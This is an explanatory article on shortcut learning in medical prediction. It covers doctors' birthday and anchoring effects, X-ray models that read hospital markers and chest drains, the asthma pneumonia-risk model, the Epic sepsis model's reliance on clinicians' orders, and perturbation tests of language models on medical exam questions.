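Age provides an unusually clean test because the risk of heart disease rises gradually, with no jump at any birthday. A patient who turned 40 last week and one who will turn 40 next week have almost the same risk, so the likelihood ratio between them is about 1. Yet Stephen Coussens, in *Behaving Discretely*, found that emergency doctors were about 10% more likely to test patients for heart disease just after their 40th birthday than just before it. Doctors who remember heart attacks as a disease of people "over 40" would produce this jump.

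*Behavioral Heuristics in Coronary-Artery Bypass Graft Surgery* (Olenski et al., 2020) reports a similar effect at age 80. Among patients admitted with a heart attack in the two weeks before their 80th birthday, 7.0% had bypass surgery, compared with 5.3% of those admitted in the two weeks after it. Surgeons have good reason to be more cautious with older patients, but an age difference of a few weeks doesn't justify this gap.

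A label in a patient's notes can have a similar influence. *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) examined about 108,000 emergency patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs who had a history of heart failure and arrived short of breath. Heart failure can cause breathlessness, but so can a blood clot in the lungs. For some patients, the triage note, written before the doctor saw them, listed heart failure as a reason for the visit. Doctors were 4.6 percentage points less likely to test these patients for a clot, against an average testing rate of 13.2%, and the tests they did order came about 15 minutes later.

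*Anchoring* means holding on to an early idea despite later evidence. In the following 30 days, doctors diagnosed clots about equally often whether or not the triage note had mentioned heart failure. The note apparently didn't identify patients at lower risk, as it might have if nurses mentioned heart failure when a patient showed clear signs of it. This finding is harder to dismiss than the laboratory experiments on misleading past patients, because the doctors were treating real people.

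### Whether simple rules are sensible

Emergency doctors have little time, and missing a heart attack is much worse than ordering an unnecessary test. A rule that looks crude by the standard of Bayes' theorem might therefore be a good one. If catching a blockage brings a benefit $B$ and a needless test costs $C$, a doctor who sees a probability $p$ of a blockage should test when:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} > \frac{C}{B}$$

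If the benefit is 49 times the cost, the doctor should test at any probability above 2%, even though nearly all tests near that threshold will be negative. A low rate of positive tests therefore does not by itself show bad judgement.

If one kind of testing error does more harm than the other, that changes where the threshold for testing should be, but not which patients are at greater risk. It could justify testing many low-risk patients, or at most using a different threshold for patients whom treatment would help less, but not testing low-risk patients while overlooking similar patients at much higher risk. Mullainathan and Obermeyer show mathematically that doctors who judge risk correctly but gain something from testing will test too many people, and never too few. The hospital's doctors both overtested and undertested. On shifts when doctors tested less, the testing rate was 87% lower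 among the lowest-risk patients and 82% lower among the highest-risk, whereas doctors who ranked patients well by risk would have cut the low-risk tests first.

De Dombal, who led the Leeds program, found that clinicians did best when errors carried harsh penalties. That is a fair reason not to judge doctors by survey questions, where a wrong answer has no consequences. It is a weaker defense of the emergency doctors, because missing a heart attack is already among the most serious errors they can make.

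Time pressure is a better defence of using few cues. Nobody can read thousands of items in a patient's record during an emergency visit, and a cut-off at age 40 is quick to apply. But a quick rule can still give chest pain the right weight. Earlier researchers, including Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1989), argued that clinicians' judgements were too complicated and that simple formulas did better. Mullainathan and Obermeyer found the opposite, and suggest this is because modern methods can make good use of many weak cues.

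Such methods need far more cases than one doctor sees. At this hospital, about 1 visit in 240 led to a positive test, so a doctor who saw 2,000 patients a year would get only eight or nine positive tests. From so few, a doctor who tried to learn the weights of 224 cues would mostly learn coincidences, and a simpler rule would probably work better. More experienced doctors at the hospital did test fewer low-risk patients and more high-risk ones, although the study can't show whether experience was the cause. Learning from mistakes is also difficult, because a patient sent home with a missed heart attack may go to a different hospital, and the first doctor may never hear of it.

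## Chest X-ray models that read the hospital instead of the lung

A computer can use far more cues than an emergency doctor can, including cues that have nothing to do with the patient's body. Chest X-rays contain many such cues. Technicians put a metal letter in the corner of the image to mark left or right, and the style of the letter varies between hospitals. Different scanners produce images with different contrast. Patients too ill to go to the radiology department have their X-ray taken in bed with a portable machine, usually from the front instead of from behind.

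Most of the models discussed here are convolutional neural networks, which use millions of adjustable numbers to calculate a probability of disease from an image's pixels. During training, software compares the output with each image's label and adjusts the numbers to reduce the error. This procedure does not require the model to use the lungs. If a certain metal letter appears more often in training images labeled as pneumonia, relying on it reduces the error, and a bright letter is often easier to detect than a faint shadow in the lung.

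Researchers usually report a model's accuracy as its AUC (area under the curve). This is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with the disease higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

### Pneumonia at three hospitals

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and a network of hospitals in Indiana. A model trained on images from Mount Sinai and the NIH had an AUC of 0.931 on new patients from those two hospitals, but only 0.815 on patients in Indiana.

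The AUC of 0.931 was misleading even for the hospitals that supplied the training images. The AUC was 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 among NIH patients alone. The combined figure is higher because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% of the NIH images. If you randomly pick one patient with pneumonia and one without from the combined test set, about 74% of the time the first comes from Mount Sinai and the second from the NIH. A model can rank such a pair correctly just by recognizing the hospital.

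Zech and colleagues tested a rule that ignored the image and scored each patient by their hospital's average pneumonia rate. Its AUC was 0.861. The rule correctly ranks the 74% of pairs in which the patient with pneumonia came from the hospital with the higher rate, and it ties on the roughly 25% of pairs from a single hospital, which count half. The network's results within each hospital were modest, so to reach 0.931 it must have correctly ranked nearly all of the pairs from different hospitals.

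Knowing which hospital an X-ray came from helps predict pneumonia, since the odds were about 0.52 at Mount Sinai and 0.012 at the NIH, a roughly 43-fold difference. But doctors already know which hospital they work in, and they order an X-ray to learn about the patient. The network's training data didn't include the base rate in Indiana, so the features that distinguished Mount Sinai from the NIH could only mislead it there.

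Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify which hospital an image came from. It was right for 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. This proves that the images contain information about their origin, but not that the pneumonia network used it. To test that more directly, they drew training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall, and varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals.

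| Pneumonia rate at the NIH | Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | AUC on new patients from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.849 | 0.683 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

The more strongly an image's hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the network did on images from the hospitals it was trained on, but it did not improve on images from Indiana. Since the researchers changed only the base rates, this is good evidence that the network used the difference between hospitals. It is weaker evidence that the imbalance made the network worse in Indiana, because only 39 Indiana images showed pneumonia, which makes the AUCs there imprecise.

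Pooling images from several hospitals causes trouble when their pneumonia rates are very different. The network can then use the hospital as a cue, which inflates the score by which people judge it. When the rates were equal, the results in Indiana agreed with those at the training hospitals. Even the original pooled network did at least as well in Indiana as networks trained only at Mount Sinai (0.756) or only at the NIH (0.725). Part of the difference in rates may not have been medical, because the software that labelled the Mount Sinai images counted pneumonia as present when a radiologist only raised it as a possibility, a looser standard than at the other hospitals.

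Covering the metal letters would not have solved the problem. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough for the second network to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Training at a single hospital does not remove every such cue either. Another network distinguished portable X-rays taken on Mount Sinai's wards from those taken in its emergency department without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one stored its images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images afterwards.

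### COVID-19 and the letters in the corner

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected the disease on chest X-rays with high accuracy. Many had taken their COVID-19 images from one source and their other images from another, so any consistent difference between the sources perfectly separated the COVID-19 images from the rest. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such networks to see what they had learned. Their COVID-19 images were 408 X-rays that other researchers had collected from scientific papers and websites, and their other images came from the NIH.

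The networks did very well on held-out images from the same two sources but lost half of their predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain. The held-out images could not reveal the problem because they contained the same differences between sources as the training images. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did badly elsewhere, even though both the positive and the negative images came from one region. Simpler models had the same problem. The problem also persisted when an image counted as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19, so different definitions of "positive" are an unlikely explanation.

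DeGrave and colleagues then looked for the cues themselves, first with *saliency maps*, which estimate how much each pixel contributed to a model's output. Their version computes, for pixel $i$ of image $x$:

$$\phi_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x',\,\alpha}\left[(x_i - x'_i)\,\frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

Here $f$ is the model's output, $x'$ is a reference image without COVID-19, and $\alpha$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that sets how far to blend from the reference to the real image. A pixel scores highly if it differs from the reference and the output is sensitive to it. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs but often highlighted the metal letters, the edges of the image and the patient's shoulders.

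A saliency map shows which parts of an image affect a model's output, but not what the model has detected there. If the map is bright over the lungs, the model might be responding to disease or to the scanner's contrast setting.

The second method trained a pair of networks to turn negative images into convincing positive ones and vice versa. These networks made the lungs cloudier or clearer, as a radiologist would expect, but they also altered letters and image borders. The COVID-19 models generally assigned the altered images to the class they had been altered to resemble. This confirms that the alterations included features the models relied on, but it doesn't show how much each feature mattered.

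Editing one feature by hand gives a more direct answer. When DeGrave and colleagues swapped the letters between a positive and a negative image, the model's log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the negative image, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the positive one. Few of 1,000 random swaps of same-sized patches had so large an effect, so the disturbance from cutting and pasting can't explain it. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to appear in the positive images, multiplied the odds by about 700. Such edits prove that a feature changed the output for those images, but they don't measure how much of the model's overall accuracy depended on it.

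Testing at another hospital can also miss a model's reliance on cues outside the lungs. Models could identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam almost as well at new hospitals as at familiar ones, and patients with COVID-19 were positioned differently from the others in both collections. Differences in positioning can therefore raise accuracy at the new hospital too. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that signs of disease accounted for only a minority of their models' performance. This is plausible, since the models lost half their performance at a new hospital and some of the rest came from positioning, but the researchers did not measure the share directly.

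How researchers collect images matters. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that differences in sharpness and contrast revealed the diagnosis in COVIDx, an early public collection assembled by computer scientists. The same test found no such differences in three collections assembled by medical professionals.

### Collapsed lungs that doctors had already treated

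A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. Doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the air out. In the NIH collection, 80% of the test images labelled as pneumothorax showed a drain.

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) describes how a radiologist read through a network's mistakes and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the test images for drains. The network's overall AUC was 0.87, but it was 0.94 for collapsed lungs with a drain and 0.77 for those without. When the network reported a collapsed lung, it was right 90% of the time in the group with drains and 60% in the group without.

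The overall figure hid this because most of the cases were easy ones. They were also the cases where a diagnosis was least useful, since someone had already made it. An untreated collapsed lung can kill. Testing at another hospital might not have exposed the fault either, because doctors elsewhere insert drains for the same reason. The model would fail when the emergency department used it on patients whom nobody had treated yet. (Treatment can distort predictions from written records in a similar way.)

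Comparing the two groups does not prove that the network used drains to make its predictions, because collapsed lungs without a drain may simply be smaller and harder to see. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) makes this less likely to be the full explanation. It found that models predicted a collapsed lung with more confidence when a drain was present, even in patients labelled as not having one. Some of those patients might have had a lung that had only just re-expanded, so the best test would be to add or remove the drain while changing nothing else.

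An audit of a model's errors also depends on what the auditor notices. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues therefore used software to group the collapsed-lung images by how the network represented them. Drains appeared in 84% of the images in a group with few errors and 17% of those in a group with many. The same technique didn't separate the important subgroups in a collection of bone X-rays, so it can help an auditor but can't show that a model has no hidden weakness.

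### Age, sex and race

A metal letter is irrelevant to pneumonia. The relevance of age and sex is harder to judge, because they are facts about the patient and often change the base rate of a disease, as they do in a doctor's illness script. Radiologists don't ordinarily try to identify a patient's race from an X-ray, but Gichoya and colleagues reported in 2022 that models can do so, even when the image is heavily corrupted.

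In *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025) examined six models trained on X-rays paired with written reports. A small additional network could predict the patient's sex from each model's internal representation with an AUC of 0.86 to 0.97, and race with 0.67 to 0.80. Sourget and colleagues note that this doesn't establish that the models use the information when they diagnose. The models' accuracy differed clearly between age groups, and less between the sexes and most racial groups.

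Even a real difference in accuracy between groups may have another cause, such as one group having more hard-to-see findings. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) points this out and controls for it by testing every group on the same mix of findings.

Training a model to ignore a cue can work well. *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs* (2020) describes a pneumonia model trained so that its output could not be used to tell whether the X-ray was taken from the front or the back. It was more accurate at outside hospitals than an ordinary model.

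Removing demographic information has been less dependable. In 2024, Yang and colleagues found that it could make a model fairer at the hospitals that supplied its training data, but did not reliably make it fairer at new ones. This may be because the correction is fitted to the patients and disease rates of the original hospitals, so a model that treats two groups equally there may not do so with a different mix of patients.

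Removing information can also reduce accuracy. Bouaziz, Chebouba and Himeur (2026), in *What Do Medical Vision-Language Models Learn in Radiology?*, tried several ways to remove traces of an image's source, and the method that removed the most also reduced diagnostic accuracy the most. This is weak evidence because they had not kept full records of their experiments, but some loss is to be expected whenever an unwanted cue overlaps with a useful one.

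### What radiologists see in half a second

Radiologists also use cues that they can't point to. In 2016, Evans and colleagues showed radiologists mammograms for half a second. The radiologists did better than chance at telling women with cancer from women without it, even when they saw only the breast opposite the one with cancer, which had no visible tumour.

The same cue may be sound when a model uses it, even though a saliency map would highlight tissue far from any tumour and a reviewer might well call it a shortcut. If the texture of the tissue in both breasts differs in women who have cancer, the connection is biological and should still hold in another hospital with another machine. The connection between a metal letter and pneumonia may not hold there, because it depends on which patients a hospital treats.

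Even a cue that appears within the body on an image may come from the machine rather than the disease. If the women with cancer had their mammograms on a different machine, the images of both breasts would carry traces of it, and a radiologist could learn to recognize those traces without realizing it. To check for this, researchers would have to test the radiologist on images from other machines and hospitals, as they would a model.

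### Whether current models still do this

They do, at least among the models researchers have been able to examine. Of the six models that Sourget and colleagues tested in 2025, five recognized collapsed lungs better when a drain was present. The sixth, CXR-CLIP, did not, but on another collection of X-rays it recognized collapsed lungs no better than chance.

The effect is sometimes smaller. In *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers on the internal representations of one of those six models. The AUC was 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without, a much smaller gap than Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had found. But software had labelled drains for the patients without a collapsed lung, and when Pedersen and colleagues looked at five images, they found drains in three labelled "no drain". Such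 errors could hide part of the gap.

General-purpose models that handle both text and images can pick up similar cues. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) reports that one such model relied heavily on "wiring", such as pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads, when separating normal from abnormal chest X-rays. These wires show that a doctor was already worried about the patient.

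Some models barely use the X-ray. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) asked eight openly available systems yes-or-no questions about X-rays, then repeated the questions with another patient's image. Of the five systems that took both text and images, three changed their answers more often when the new patient differed on the finding in question. LLaVA-Med, a medical model, answered yes to every question. Mistral-Small-4 kept 87% of its correct answers when a photograph of a cat replaced every X-ray. A language model that received no image scored 55.3% overall, higher than both. On a balanced set of 200 cases, two radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

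Swapping whole images shows whether a model uses the picture, but not which part of it. To find out which part, researchers increasingly use *counterfactual images*, in which software changes one feature of a real X-ray and tries to leave the rest alone. In *RoentMod*, Cooke, Jung and colleagues (2025) added single diseases to normal X-rays and tested four models on the edited images, two of them large general-purpose X-ray models. In all four, adding one disease changed the scores for the others. For example, adding fluid in the lungs affected the score for a hernia.

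The method depends on accurate edits. Radiologists judged 93% of the images realistic, but for most of the other diseases, 35% to 50% of the images also showed an unrequested enlarged heart. A model that reported an enlarged heart in those images was right. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (Xing, Rasal and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by checking that an edit that changes nothing returns the original image, and that reversing an edit restores the original. Passing both checks doesn't guarantee that the software changed only what it was told to.

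Cooke and colleagues also trained a new model on a mix of real and edited images. It relied much less on unrelated diseases, and at outside hospitals it beat a comparable model on five of six diseases. But each edited image had only one disease added, and the new model tended to miss a second disease once it had found one.

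## The model that rated asthma as protective

Written medical records contain traces of treatment, just as X-rays can show chest drains. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of Pittsburgh, Carnegie Mellon University and elsewhere wanted a model to identify pneumonia patients who could safely stay at home. *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods on the records of 14,199 patients from 78 American hospitals. About 11% of the patients died.

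One method produced if-then rules. For example, a rule in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) predicts high risk if systolic blood pressure is below 60. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the method also learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients.

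In the records, pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than average. Caruana and colleagues explain that hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment was very effective. In a later talk, *Transparent ML* (2017), Caruana adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. They may therefore arrive with milder pneumonia, and that part of their advantage would remain if doctors sent them home, but any part due to intensive care would disappear. Caruana and colleagues don't measure how much each contributed.

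The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one set of patients they achieved an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of cues. But the researchers judged the networks too risky to use on patients and chose logistic regression.

Nobody had seen the asthma pattern inside a network, but the researchers inferred it was there because the networks had learned from the same kind of data as the rules. They could have corrected it, for instance by retraining without the asthma patients, but they worried about similar patterns they didn't know about. If pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. Logistic regression had made the same mistake about asthma, but anyone could see the weight and change it.

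They may not have given up much accuracy. On the 14,199 hospital patients, the networks' AUC was only about 0.02 higher, and Cooper and colleagues found that the error rates of all eight methods were within one percentage point of each other.

### A model that people can read

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues analysed the same 14,199 cases with a *generalized additive model*, which adds a separate contribution from each cue and from some pairs of cues:

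$$\log\frac{P(\text{death})}{1-P(\text{death})} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

Here $\beta_0$ is a constant, and each $f_j$ is a curve that shows how one cue changes the log odds of death. Unlike the straight lines in logistic regression, these curves can take almost any shape, but a doctor can still inspect them one at a time. The model had 46 terms for single cues and 10 for pairs of cues, and its AUC of 0.857 was slightly better than logistic regression's 0.843.

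The asthma term was negative, as in the 1990s. An expert can set it to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Neither change guarantees the right number, because the records contain little about what happens to asthma patients who aren't treated promptly. The right number has to come from medical knowledge or other data.

Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and Caruana and colleagues suspected the same cause. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a summary of a talk by Caruana, explains that nobody noticed the chest pain problem in the 1990s because the rule-learning program had no rule about it. The researchers were right to suspect that the networks might contain other dangerous patterns, but reading the program's rules had revealed only one of the problems in the data.

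Catching a mistake in a readable model also takes a reader who can recognize it. The asthma term looks wrong to anyone who knows that asthma narrows the airways, which is the disease's "fault" in the terminology of illness scripts. A misleading term that agreed with medical expectations would probably go unnoticed. Caruana and colleagues also warn against treating the curves as causes, since adding or removing a cue can change the curves for the others. For example, if they had deleted asthma from the data and retrained the model, the term for wheezing might have picked up part of the same pattern.

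### The effect of changing the treatment

In the diagram below, a plus sign means that one thing makes the next more likely, and a minus sign means less likely.

```
Asthma ---(+)---> Intensive care ---(-)---> Death
  |                                           ^
  +--------------------(+)--------------------+
```

Asthma directly raises a patient's risk of death, but it also leads to intensive care, which lowers that risk. The records show the combined effect. Someone deciding whether to send a patient home needs to know the risk without intensive care.

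Made-up numbers can illustrate the difference. Suppose doctors ignore how ill patients are when choosing who in each group gets intensive care, so that any difference in death rates within a group comes from the care alone.

| Patients | Share sent to intensive care | Death rate with intensive care | Death rate without it | Overall death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 90% | 5% | 25% | 7% |
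| Without asthma | 20% | 5% | 10% | 9% |

The overall rate for patients with asthma is an average over the treatments they receive:

$$P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma}) = 0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.25 = 0.07$$

A model trained on these records would correctly predict a 7% risk for patients with asthma and 9% for the others. If the hospital then sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 8%, all the patients with asthma go home. If home care is no better than ordinary hospital care, 250 of every 1,000 of them die instead of 70. The 0.9 in the calculation reflected how doctors used to treat these patients, and the new policy changes it to 0.

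Statisticians write the probability the hospital needed as $P(\text{death} \mid \text{asthma}, do(\text{home}))$, where *do* means that somebody sets the treatment instead of observing it. In the example, this probability is 25%. To decide who should have intensive care, the hospital should compare each group's death rates with and without it. Intensive care saves 20 in every 100 patients with asthma and 5 in every 100 without asthma.

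Testing the model at a new hospital would probably not expose this problem. A metal letter on an X-ray may predict nothing at another hospital, but doctors at most hospitals have good reason to treat pneumonia urgently in a patient with asthma. Wherever they do, the model's predictions will look accurate. The pattern appeared in the original records even though they covered 78 hospitals in 23 states.

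In the 1990s, Ambrosino and colleagues pointed out that relying on any model trained on these hospital patients means assuming that those at low risk in hospital would be no more likely to die at home. One of their rule sets labelled 1,521 of 4,352 test patients as low-risk, and only 15 of them died. That death rate met the clinicians' target of about 1%, but it doesn't show how many would have died at home.

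Records of patients treated at home would help, but doctors presumably sent home the patients they thought would be safe there. Cooper and colleagues wanted the predictions carefully validated, preferably in randomized trials, in which chance decides who gets which care. But Caruana and colleagues note that it is usually unethical to randomize patients' care just to obtain better training data.

### A sepsis model that used doctors' orders

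A model can also use doctors' decisions directly as cues. The additive pneumonia model predicted a lower risk for patients with no recorded value for a common kidney test, apparently because doctors don't order the test for people who look healthy.

The Epic Sepsis Model relied on such information much more heavily. Epic Systems, an American health-records company, built it to warn of sepsis by recalculating each hospital patient's risk every 15 to 20 minutes. The University of Michigan paused the model's alerts in April 2020.

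*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospitalizations at the University of Michigan, when hundreds of American hospitals were already using it. Its AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. It raised alerts in 18% of hospitalizations but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. Only 7% of the patients with sepsis were flagged by the model and had not received antibiotics in time.

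In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, study co-author Karandeep Singh explains that Epic instead identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict when doctors would recognize sepsis, and doctors sometimes miss it.

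In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues examined how the sepsis model's accuracy depended on what doctors had already done. They used 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan, 4.9% of them with sepsis, and repeated the evaluation with progressively earlier cut-offs.

| Predictions included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
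|---|---|---|---|
| All predictions until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before the criteria and before any order suggesting treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The orders were for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures (which look for bacteria in the blood) and lactate, a blood test that doctors use when they suspect sepsis. Suppose a doctor notices that a patient is confused and breathing fast, suspects sepsis, and orders antibiotics. The model uses the order in the record as a cue and raises its predicted risk. An hour later the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis. The model is credited with predicting sepsis an hour early, although its prediction came from the doctor's suspicion. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors placed at least one of these orders before the patient met the criteria.

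Early prediction is also harder because the record contains less information. To separate the two effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51 between the last two cut-offs, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. If the simple model is a fair guide, more than half of the Epic model's drop came from the difficulty of predicting early, and a smaller part from its use of doctors' orders.

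The AUC of 0.47 may be worse than guessing only because of how Kamran and colleagues calculated it. They used each patient's highest score before the cut-off, and patients without sepsis may have had more chances to receive a high score. The typical patient without sepsis stayed for 86 hours, while half of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within five hours. Either way, the model was of little use for finding patients with sepsis whom doctors did not yet suspect of having it.

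A sepsis prediction made before the patient meets the formal criteria may still come too late. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment*, 153 clinicians read descriptions of real cases and recommended starting antibiotics an average of seven hours before the patient met a standard definition of sepsis. Epic responded to the 2024 study in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, published by Becker's Hospital Review, saying that organizations using the model with different workflows had published evidence of benefits to patients. Such benefits are possible because an alert might prompt a busy team to act on a suspicion it already had, which the AUC would not measure.

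### The revised sepsis model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can adjust it to their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital and emergency visits at four American health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026). The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 for predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis. It was slightly lower, from 0.80 to 0.90, for predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture.

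The new version therefore appears to identify many patients before doctors act, but it still raises many false alarms. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the health system. The results also exclude patients who met the criteria in their first hour without a blood count, because the model isn't reliable for them. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

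Wong and colleagues' definition of sepsis also depends on doctors' judgement, because it counts a patient only if doctors had ordered a culture and given antibiotics. The study therefore can't show whether the model finds cases that doctors miss entirely, and it wasn't designed to test whether the alerts save lives. In August 2025, 95 health care organizations with 731 hospitals were using the second version of the model, and more than 100 organizations were still using the first.

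### The same cue in a different use

Predictions that are unsafe for choosing treatment can still be useful. A hospital that wants to know how many beds it will need next week has to predict what will happen under the care its doctors usually give, and an order for antibiotics is a good cue for this. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, describes the unrepaired pneumonia model as good for health insurers, though it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide treatment.

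Repairing the model could make its forecasts worse. In the made-up example, if the predicted risk for patients with asthma were raised to 25%, a hospital would expect 250 deaths among 1,000 such patients, when 70 would die under its usual care. The company that assembled the pneumonia records wanted to compare hospitals' death rates after adjusting for how ill their patients were, which also requires the risk under typical hospital care.

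These uses are safe only if they don't change the care. If an insurer noticed the low death rate among patients with asthma and stopped paying for their intensive care, it would make the same mistake as the hospital that sent them home. A bed forecast could do similar harm if managers used it to cut intensive care beds for patients whose predicted risk was low because they had been getting intensive care.

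The asthma model complicates Geirhos and colleagues' definition of a shortcut, because its predictions could be accurate in every hospital and still be dangerous as a guide to treatment. Whether asthma is a sound cue for low risk depends on which decision the prediction will inform, so any statement of how a model should behave has to name that decision.

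## Language models on altered exam questions and new evidence

Caruana and colleagues could read the asthma term directly from their model. Nobody can do that with a large language model, a neural network that has learned to predict the next word of a text by adjusting billions of numbers. Researchers mostly have to use such a model's answers to infer how it reaches a diagnosis.

For years those answers came from medical exams. In *From Small to Large*, Nananukul and Kejriwal (2026) ran 14 models in September 2026 on several public question sets, including MedQA, which is drawn from the US medical licensing exam. GPT-5.6 Luna and Qwen 3.7 Plus each got 94.7% of the MedQA questions right, compared with 87% for human experts. But a high score on familiar items is weak evidence about which rule a system has learned, as we saw with the network that sorted stars and moons by position.

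A *perturbation test* changes a question so that sound reasoning still leads to the right answer but the familiar answer no longer works. The researcher then measures how far accuracy drops. DeGrave and colleagues did much the same with X-rays by swapping the metal letters between images. The drop is easy to interpret only if both versions are equally hard for someone who reasons well. The obvious way to check is to give both to people.

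### "None of the other answers"

Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, took 100 MedQA questions and replaced the correct option in each ("Reassurance" in one question) with "None of the other answers". A clinician then checked whether the new option was correct, and it was for 68 questions. In the rest, one of the remaining options had presumably become defensible. Six models, prompted to reason step by step, answered both versions of the 68 questions.

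| Model | Original questions | Altered questions | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 93% | 84% | 9 |
| o3-mini | 96% | 79% | 16 |
| GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash (order uncertain) | 88%, 93%, 85% | 62%, 59%, 49% | 26, 34, 37 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81% | 43% | 38 |

The paper's text and its table differ on how much each of the three models in the third row dropped. GPT-4o has the smallest drop of the three in the text and in the press summary, Scimex's *AI may be good at parroting medical answers*, but the largest in the table.

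DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, whose scores fell least, are reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Longer reasoning may not explain their smaller losses, though. In *Medmarks*, Warner, Grandhi and colleagues (2026) found that letting OpenAI's gpt-oss models reason for longer improved their scores on all but two of the medical tests, and one of those two was a set of none-of-the-above questions. All six of Bedi and colleagues' models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the figures don't describe current systems.

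### From a drop to "just matching patterns"

Bedi and colleagues argue that a model that truly reasons should do equally well on the original and altered questions, and that a drop on the altered ones suggests pattern matching. The Decoder's headline makes a stronger claim: *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning and are just matching patterns, study finds*.

The "just" doesn't follow from the results. A model that only recognized familiar answers would choose the next most familiar one on the altered questions and score close to zero. Suppose a model answers a share $s$ of the questions by a method that still works after the change, and a share $f$ only because the expected answer is listed. Its accuracy is then $s + f$ on the original questions and $s$ on the altered ones. For DeepSeek-R1, $s$ would be 84% and $f$ 9%; for Llama-3.3-70B, they would be 43% and 38%. A mixed strategy fits every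 row of the table, and physicians use a mixed strategy too.

Even this estimate of $s$ could be too high. "None of the other answers" was correct in all 68 altered questions, so a program that always chose it would have scored 100% without knowing any medicine. Including some questions in which "none" was wrong would have shown whether a model favored that option regardless of the question.

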